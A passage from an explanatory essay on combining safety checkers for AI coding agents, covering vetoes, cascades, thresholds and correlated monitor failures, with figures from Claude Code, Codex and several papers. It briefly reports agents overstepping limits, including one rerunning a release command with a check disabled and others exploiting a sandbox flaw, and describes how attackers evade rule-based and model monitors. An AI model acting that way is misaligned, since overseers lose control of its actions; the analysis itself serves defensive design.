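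In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same choice in organisations. They compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, where any one unit can approve it. Even if people in both judge projects equally well, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. Which organisation does better depends on how many of the proposals are bad and how harmful each kind of error is.

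A system in which any checker can veto is a hierarchy in this sense. For two identical checkers, giving each of them a veto is better than requiring both to object if

d × C_miss × m(1 − m) > (1 − d) × C_block × f(1 − f)

where d is the share of actions that are dangerous, C_miss is the cost of a miss and C_block is the cost of a false block. With the error rates in the table and 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, separate vetoes are better if a miss costs more than about 218 times as much as a false block.

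Designers can also create a polyarchy by accident. If an agent can take a refused request to a second reviewer, it needs only one approval, and the chance that a dangerous request succeeds rises from 10% to 19%.

### Panels of language models

Between the two extremes, a designer can choose how many objections are enough to block an action. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best size for a committee and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of each extra evaluation. For language models, the right number of objections depends on how they err, and they tend to approve too much.

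*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the bad feedback. When four objections were enough to reject feedback, the panel rejected 30.9% of the bad and still accepted 95.5% of the good. This is a good reason not to choose a majority vote by default, although judging feedback is a different task from reviewing an agent's commands, and the better rule still accepted more than two-thirds of the bad feedback. The researchers also needed human-labelled feedback to find that four was the best number.

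A panel also needs a rule for missing votes. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, often because the model had not followed the required format. If all 14 judges answer, blocking on four objections is the same as requiring 11 approvals. If some do not, requiring 11 approvals counts each missing answer as an objection, which is safer for a veto but produces more false blocks.

Voting and vetoes can also work together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype in which a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, votes on proposed changes to cloud systems. A change needs enough approvals, weighted by each model's reliability, and a confident objection from a critical role blocks it regardless of the other votes. In tests, adding the vetoes reduced the share of unsafe changes approved from 3.7% to 0.3% and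 raised the share of safe changes rejected from 2.6% to 3.1%.

If 10 changes in 10,000 were unsafe, the vetoes would cause about 147 extra false blocks for each extra unsafe change they stopped. That many false blocks would be worth accepting if an unsafe change might delete the only backup of a database, but not if it might just restart a test server. He and Yu generated the scenarios from their own templates, so the error rates could be much worse on real changes.

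### Cascades

A panel runs several checkers on each action, which is slow and expensive. A cascade, such as Claude Code's two-stage review, avoids most of that work by running a quick, strict check first and sending only the actions it flags to a slower second check. The system blocks an action only if both stages object. As with any two checkers that must agree, this reduces false blocks but lets a harmful action through if either stage misses it.

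The stages are rarely independent, though, and in Claude Code the same model performs both. The formulas therefore need the second stage's behaviour on the actions that the first stage has flagged:

false-block rate = f₁ × share of flagged harmless actions that the second stage also blocks

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases

Anthropic measured both stages before it introduced auto mode:

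| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' work | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By these figures, the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions it received, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the leaks. The gap between the last two fits the classifier's tendency to misjudge what the user agreed to, since overeager actions usually have some connection to the user's request and data leaks usually have none. But the comparison is rough because 52 is a small sample and Anthropic generated the leaks artificially.

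The saving in computation follows from a simple formula:

cost per action = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the two stages, and e is the share of actions that the first stage sends on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first version was a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of conversations. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

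They then replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the guarded model already produces. The probe uses almost no computing power and sent 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, which reduced total computation about eightfold. The finished system needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of classifiers.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first published version of these classifiers. Some of those refusals would have been correct, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false-block rate. The earlier cascade had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%, so the probe's main benefit was that it reduced compute.

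### When dangerous actions are rare

Even if a system wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be wrong, because harmless actions greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Assume that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous and that the rates from Anthropic's real actions apply. The first stage alone catches about 9 of the 10 and blocks 8.5% of the other 9,990, or about 849 harmless actions. Both stages together catch about 8 and block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly one in six of their blocks is right.

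The share of dangerous actions is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Stages | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First only | 0.9 | 850 | 1 in 911 |
| 1 | Both | 0.8 | 40 | 1 in 49 |
| 10 | First only | 9.3 | 849 | 1 in 92 |
| 10 | Both | 8.3 | 40 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | First only | 93 | 842 | 1 in 10 |
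| 100 | Both | 83 | 40 | 2 in 3 |

The checker is equally accurate in every row with the same stages. Security engineers met this problem in systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that the false-alarm rate limits how useful these systems can be, because attacks make up so little of the traffic.

OpenAI's snapshot of Codex is a possible example. In a separate measurement, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that people had approved. If it wrongly refused 0.9% of 720 harmless requests, that would be six or seven denials, and the snapshot contained seven. All seven could therefore be false blocks, but some could be dangerous requests of a kind that people approve carelessly, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

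When dangerous actions are common, by contrast, a larger share of blocks is correct. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the right targets sat beside very similar wrong ones, such as cancelling one of several stale jobs on a shared computer cluster. The classifier reviewed 160 actions, 91 of which exceeded the user's authorisation. It missed 70.3% of those 91 and blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions, both far worse than in Anthropic's tests. Even so, 27 of its 49 blocks were right, a much higher share than one in six, because most of the actions were dangerous.

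Ji and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test and warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%. The result is still informative because both error rates rose. A stricter setting would have reduced the misses but blocked even more harmless actions, so the classifier needs better information or better judgement on such tasks. The agent also made 51 unauthorised changes, 36% of all the dangerous actions in the test, by editing files in the project folder. Auto mode permits these edits without review, so no classifier setting could have stopped them.

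### Choosing a threshold

Many checkers produce a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. If the score is a reliable estimate of the probability p that an action is dangerous, the choice is simple. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule of choosing whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Here, that means blocking if

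p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a false block wastes one minute, and repairing the damage from a missed dangerous action takes two working days, or 960 minutes. The threshold is then 1/961, so the checker should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. This is less strict than it seems, because if 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the average action carries a 0.1% risk.

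A language model that answers yes or no gives no such probability, and a percentage it states in words may be badly wrong. The designer can instead compare settings with measured error rates. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, using only Claude Code's first stage prevents about one more dangerous action than using both stages, but blocks about 809 more harmless ones. The first stage alone is therefore better if a miss is more than about 778 times as bad as a false block. At 960 minutes per miss, it is slightly better, because errors take up about 1,480 minutes per 10,000 actions, compared with 1,670 when using both stages.

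As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) pointed out, the best setting depends on the costs and the share of dangerous actions only through one ratio:

(d × C_miss) / ((1 − d) × C_block)

Making the doer ten times less likely to propose something dangerous has almost the same effect on this ratio as making the damage ten times smaller. With 1 dangerous action in 10,000 instead of 10, the first stage alone is worthwhile only if a miss does about 7,800 times as much harm as a false block. A safer doer therefore justifies a more lenient checker, and designers should reconsider the threshold whenever they replace the model. They should not rely only on the average rate of dangerous proposals in quiet periods, because a prompt injection can suddenly make most of the doer's proposals dangerous.

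A single threshold for everything an agent does is also wasteful, because costs vary so much between actions. He and Yu's prototype uses two reviewers for low-risk changes, four for medium-risk ones and seven for high-risk ones, which raises the median review time from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. Claude Code's classifier also seems to be stricter where more is at stake. In Ji and colleagues' test, it blocked 9% of the harmless actions in low-risk settings and 35% in high-risk ones such as production systems, while misses fell from 88% to 75%. (These figures include the file edits that it never reviewed.)

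Some harms are hard to quantify. For weapons-related requests, Cunningham and colleagues often fixed the rate of false blocks instead, setting each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They could then compare classifiers by how many attacks each one let through. This makes the comparison fair, but someone still has to decide whether 0.1% is an acceptable rate of false blocks.

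### When false blocks make a system less safe

The calculation that slightly favoured Claude Code's first stage assumed that users would tolerate its false blocks. An agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 67% chance of finishing without a false block when both stages run, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance with the first stage alone. Some users would switch the checker off, and it would then catch no harmful actions.

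If a share s of the work moves to sessions without a checker, the overall miss rate becomes

s + (1 − s) × m

The first stage misses 6.6% and the cascade misses 17%, so the stricter design loses its advantage in misses once 11% of the work is unchecked. Under the costs assumed earlier, it becomes the more expensive design once a little over 2% is unchecked. Unchecked shares of this size are realistic, since Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

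Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, made the same argument about OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to a program. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. In their analysis, a comment is worth making if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

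The middle term, checking time, applies even to correct comments, since a programmer has to read and verify each one. Suppose fixing a bug early saves 100 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 10. A comment then needs about a 14% chance of being right for the expected benefit to match the expected harm.

A veto can be wrong more often than this and still be acceptable if the agent deals with the block itself. According to Anthropic, a false block in auto mode usually leads to a single retry. The "one in six" in the example would be intolerable if each block interrupted a person, but it may go almost unnoticed if the agent recovers in a few seconds. Making false blocks less disruptive is therefore another way to make a strict threshold practical.

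Anthropic's later results are harder to interpret because they don't include a false-block rate. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository and its surroundings. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Better information could plausibly reduce both misses and false blocks, but a stricter threshold would also have reduced the misses.

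Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could explain that figure, because at the original false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a denial. To find out, someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions and count how many were dangerous.

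## Making the components fail independently

The formulas for combining vetoes assume that checkers make independent mistakes, but two checkers often share a weakness. They may read the same misleading file, run on the same company's servers, or have learned from much the same text. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one such cause makes several components fail together.

### What correlation does to a second checker

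The correlation ρ measures how far two checkers' misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are independent. For checkers with equal miss rates, it is 1 if they always miss the same actions. He and Yu define it for the errors of two AI reviewers, and rearranging their definition gives the share of dangerous actions that both miss:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If each checker misses 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The last column of the table assumes that either checker can veto, that each blocks 2% of harmless actions, and that these errors are as correlated as the misses.

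| Correlation | Both miss | Chance that one checker misses what the other has missed | False-block rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 2.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate. When models from the same family review a change, He and Yu's system assumes a high correlation, up to 1, unless there is better evidence. This default is cautious, but it makes the designer justify a lower number.

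A doer and its checker can share mistakes too. If an agent mistakes a customer database for a test copy because of its name and tries to delete it, a checker prone to the same confusion will approve the deletion, even if it reads the name from an independent record. A checker's miss rate on a standard test can therefore be lower than its miss rate on the dangerous actions this particular doer proposes, which is the rate that matters.

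### Why separately written programs fail together

Components built by separate teams do not fail independently, even if the teams never talk to each other, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to be hard for everyone. Two software researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, explained this in 1985.

Suppose a fifth of all dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and each of two checkers misses half of the hard ones, at random, and none of the others. Each checker then misses 10% of all dangerous actions. A quarter of the hard ones get past both checkers, which is 5% of all dangerous actions. If the checkers' misses were independent across all dangerous actions, the figure would be 1%. Their misses have a correlation of 0.44, even though the checkers share no parts and neither influenced the other.

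Later work extended the argument to programs built by different methods. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result as

joint failure probability = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the failure probabilities of the two programs. θ_A is the difficulty of an input for method A, meaning the chance that a program built with that method fails on it, and θ_B is the same for method B. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and in the example it is 4%. It can be close to zero or negative if different inputs are hard for each method. Building the second program with a different method can therefore reduce joint failures more than having a second team use the same method.

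In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Critics objected that students working under a simplified process were a poor substitute for industrial teams. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption of independence and had not claimed that diverse versions were useless.

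Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, accept that controlled experiments do not adequately replicate industrial development, because realistic ones cost too much. But the difficulty argument does not depend on who writes the programs. Littlewood and Rushby note that Knight and Leveson's experiments also showed that diversity can bring considerable benefits on average. Their results are a reason not to multiply the versions' failure rates together, but a second version may still be worth having.

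Popov and Strigini's own model shows when it is. They imagine a list of all the mistakes a development team could make. Mistake i has a chance pᵢ of ending up in a finished program and a chance qᵢ of causing a failure on a given demand:

average failure probability of one version = Σ pᵢqᵢ

average failure probability of two versions together = Σ pᵢ²qᵢ

If no mistake has more than a 10% chance of being in a program, a second version reduces the average failure probability at least tenfold. A second version gives little protection against a mistake that nearly every team makes, such as misreading an ambiguous requirement. Nobody can measure all the pᵢ and qᵢ in practice, so a manager cannot use the model to decide whether to pay for a second version or spend the money improving the first.

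### When multiplying is justified

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which a designer can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and it was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design fault. The designer can therefore estimate the probability that the backup contains any fault, instead of how often it fails, and multiply that by the probability that the main system fails on a demand.

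They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it never has a critical failure, however long it runs. The bound follows in a few steps:

1. The whole system fails only on a demand that defeats both channels.
2. A perfect simple channel never fails. For the system to fail, the main channel must fail and the simple channel must be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the main channel does.
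4. The simple channel either contains a fault or does not, whatever demand comes next. Knowing that it has one therefore reveals nothing about whether the main channel will fail on that demand.
5. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

If the main channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Differences in difficulty between demands don't undermine this bound, because a perfect channel handles the hard demands as well as the easy ones.

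The argument treats both probabilities as known, but in reality an assessor has to estimate them. If the main channel fails in testing, the assessor may start to doubt whether the engineers understood the requirements for either channel. Littlewood and Rushby cover such doubts with a common-cause term C, the probability that something defeats both channels at once:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(main channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

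Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which brings the total to about 2 in 100,000. Making each channel ten times better would only halve the total, because C would account for nearly all of the remainder. The bound also requires that the channels share very little machinery and that the simple channel be given the right safety properties. The chance of imperfection is a matter of judgement. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing it.

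Testing cannot settle the matter, because a perfect channel and one that almost never fails both pass every test. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability no greater than some tiny number ε. If p_A is the main channel's failure probability and q the chance that the simple channel is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

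P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + p_A × q

For a reactor with 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails. But if the other two values are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the bound is about 11 in 100,000, and ε accounts for 10 of those 11. A failure rate that seems negligible over the life of one plant can therefore make up most of the bound, because it isn't multiplied by another small probability.

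### Monitors that trip without need

Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to a complex controller that runs continuously while a simple monitor looks for unsafe behaviour. The same reasoning gives two bounds:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F × P₁

rate of needless trips ≤ M₂ + T × P₂

F is the controller's failure rate, and P₁ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. P₂ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it trip needlessly, and T is how often it would do so if it had that fault. M₁ and M₂ cover anything the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. If P₂ is 1 in 1,000 and T is once per 1,000 hours, the second bound is one needless trip per million hours, plus M₂. The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the loss from that kind of failure.

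A needless trip can be dangerous even if the monitor has no fault. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the plane rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor was designed to treat any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main flight instruments.

Attempts to prevent false alarms can also destroy independence. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that unit's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps but still counted as working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added the condition to avoid false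 alarms.

### Why a sandbox may qualify and a language model does not

A simple sandbox could plausibly serve as the possibly perfect channel. Suppose a coding agent might send private files to an outsider, and the sandbox denies it all network access. Engineers can state the rule in one sentence and verify the small amount of code that enforces it. If that code and the system beneath it are correct, the agent cannot send a file out over the network, however it words the command.

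A language model cannot serve as the possibly perfect component because testers have already seen it fail. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound equals the failure probability of the other channel. Suppose a reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands. Adding a sandbox with a 1% chance of containing a flaw reduces the bound to 0.11%. If the addition were instead a second model that also misses 11%, both would miss 1.2% of dangerous commands if their failures were independent, but 6.1% if the correlation were 0.5.

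The sandbox also helps more against an attacker. Someone who finds wording that always deceives the reviewer raises its miss rate to 100%, but the sandbox still has a 99% chance of being sound. The remaining 1% is the chance that the sandbox has a flaw, not the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker who finds such a flaw can use it every time.

The bound applies only if the sandbox stops the action whatever the reviewer decides. Codex does not meet this condition, because its reviewer can approve a command to run with access that the sandbox would otherwise deny. For those commands, only the reviewer can prevent harm. Exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions also weaken the claim of perfection, because each can contain a flaw like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in the package service. A sandbox without network access has no such service to attack, but many coding tasks need network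 access.

### How alike the mistakes of language models are

When both checkers can make mistakes, the designer needs to know how much those mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Having the same developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

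These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A veto's reliability depends on how often both checkers are wrong at once, and checkers that wrongly approve an action have only one wrong answer available. A designer therefore cannot use these percentages as correlations in the joint-miss formula.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied whether models judge similar models leniently in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models marked other models' written answers without access to the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model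 got 41%. The leniency remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

This is a concern for any product whose planner and critic come from the same model family, as Chrome's do, because a critic that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to flag it. However, Goel and colleagues found a correlation, not a cause, and their judges marked exam answers, which is different from reviewing commands.

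They also found, across 130 models, that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern among AI agents in financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. As models improve, a second checker therefore adds less than it seems to, but the pair can still miss less overall. Higher correlation alone is not a reason to prefer weak checkers. For example, two checkers that each miss 2% with a correlation of 0.6 jointly miss 1.2%, while two that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.3 jointly miss 3.7%.

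The most direct evidence on vetoes comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, in which Yang (2026) tested five checkers on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. Four were language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The fifth was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
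|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two models had a correlation of about 0.43, almost the same as in the example with hard and easy actions. Difficulty may well explain much of it, but Yang's estimates of its share ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method, and the data could not narrow that range. Changing the supplier did not clearly help. When Yang added a model from a third company, DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with those of all four other models but not detectably with those of the rules.

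A checker's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it contributed alongside other checkers. Yang added rules for cloud systems to the rule-based checker, which lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed, because the models already recognised the actions those rules blocked.

Yang's results do not establish that the rules fail independently of the models, even though their joint miss rate was close to the prediction. That rate rests on only 7 joint misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and a formal test for independence failed. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection on cloud systems and similar subjects, most of which they did not cover. On another team's collection of risky code, where every checker missed most cases, the misses of rules and models overlapped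 much more. No one tried to attack the checkers either. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the model to catch it.

### Overlap among alignment techniques

Developers also use several methods at once to train the doer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why independence matters with an example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

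Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might cause them to fail. They judged from the literature, without running experiments, whether each condition would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing. In the table, "yes" means that it would.

| Technique | Developers unwilling to bear its cost | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging a task is nearly as hard as doing it | Unsafe generalisation |
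|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's outputs | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback: another model rates them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
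| Representation engineering: developers alter internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI: a predictor without goals | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification: a person divides tasks among AIs, and a new model learns from the result | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Early deception means a model learns to pretend to share its developers' goals before alignment training can correct it. Emergent misalignment means a model trained on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, then behaves badly in many other areas. Unsafe generalisation means a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

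AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same failure modes. Human feedback shares all of them except collusion, because it involves no second AI. These three techniques are also the easiest to fit into current training, but combining them may give less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, unsafe generalisation, so Dung and Mai suggest combining them, though nobody knows whether debate works well in practice.

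The table can't show how strongly failures are correlated, because two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail on different occasions, and a "yes" could stand for a 2% chance of failure or a 90% one. The result also depends on which techniques and conditions Dung and Mai chose and how broadly they defined them. Some entries are debatable by their own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring, which they consider a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training. A language-model checker loses some of that advantage if its developers trained it with the same techniques as the doer.

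### Ways to reduce shared failures

A designer can make components differ in several ways, each with its own cost.

| What differs | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The checker asks the cloud provider who uses a database, instead of relying on the agent's account | Someone has to build and protect a second source, and outdated records cause false blocks |
| Method | A fixed rule or sandbox backs up a language model | Rules cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and they need maintenance |
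| Sensors | One shutdown channel measures temperature and the other pressure | Extra equipment to buy, calibrate and repair |
| Training | The checker learns from different data than the doer | A separate model is expensive to train and may be less capable |
| Supplier | The doer and checker come from different companies | A second contract, and private data goes to another company |

For software agents, varying the checkers' information and methods deserves funding first. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that checkers reading the same record can be fooled together, and recommends giving them different records and adding a rule engine. Yang's results also support using different methods. Using different suppliers protects against one company's outages, but there is only weak evidence that it makes misjudgements independent. Nobody seems to have measured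 how much separate training would help a checker of agent actions.

Popov and Strigini call it "forced" diversity when engineers deliberately use different principles, design methods or tools. They expect it to work better than merely keeping teams apart, but how much better is unknown. A designer therefore has to measure the result:

1. Collect dangerous actions that resemble the agent's real work, including some that the agent itself proposed.
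2. Run every checker on every action, even after one has vetoed it. A system that stops at the first veto never records what the other checkers would have decided.
3. Count the actions that both checkers missed, and compare their share with the product of the two miss rates.
4. Repeat the comparison for each type of action, since two checkers may look independent overall but share a blind spot for, say, database commands.
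5. Try every attack that defeats one checker on the others.

Two details can distort the result. Some checkers can refer an action to a person instead of deciding. The OpenAI model in Yang's study did this so often that its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and the choice of how to count them reversed five of the study's conclusions. The provider may also run a different model version from the one the tester requested. This happened with one of Yang's checkers in 50 of 112 batches, so testers should record the version with every verdict.

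The test also needs many examples, because joint misses are rare when checkers work well. To show with 95% confidence that two checkers jointly miss fewer than 1 dangerous action in 1,000, a designer needs about 3,000 dangerous examples with no joint misses. With fewer examples, basing the design on the upper end of the confidence interval for the joint miss rate is safer than using the product of their individual miss rates.

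## Finding the failures that arise where components meet

System failures come from the way working components interact, so measuring how often two checkers miss the same action will not reveal them. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these failures "normal accidents", and Bloomfield and Rushby trace many of them to designers who drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A designer can look for them by listing the assumptions built into each component about the components it connects to, and asking what would happen if each assumption were false. Several well-known accidents exposed false assumptions of this kind, and software agents depend on many of the same assumptions.

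### One layer disables or delays another

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Two automatic systems in the car could have braked hard for her, Uber's experimental driving software and Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but neither did. Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two technical reasons for switching off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret signals. The car's brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one.

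Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also treated objects of unknown type as stationary and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

Two more rules then delayed the braking. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software waited one second to recheck the hazard and give the human operator time to take over, but it didn't alert her. After that second, it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

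Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented the collision. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, 20 m/s² each second, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

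Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the results suggest that Uber had switched off a better emergency braking system than its own.

That left the operator, who was watching a television show on her phone. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee also rode in each test car.

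A designer can find this kind of mismatch by listing which protections are active in each operating mode. Volvo's emergency braking was on when a person drove the car but off when the experimental software drove, which was when the car most needed it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command takes priority. It also removed the one-second wait and let its software brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe.

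Software agents can switch off protections too. In one of the internal incidents Anthropic describes, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with the check turned off. Claude Code's classifier should block such a retry. A release server that always runs the check would be safer, because the agent couldn't turn the check off.

### A powerful component relies on one reading

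Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. Boeing added it because, in some unusual manoeuvres, the controls would otherwise have felt lighter than regulations allow. As House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) pointed out, every 737 MAX had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

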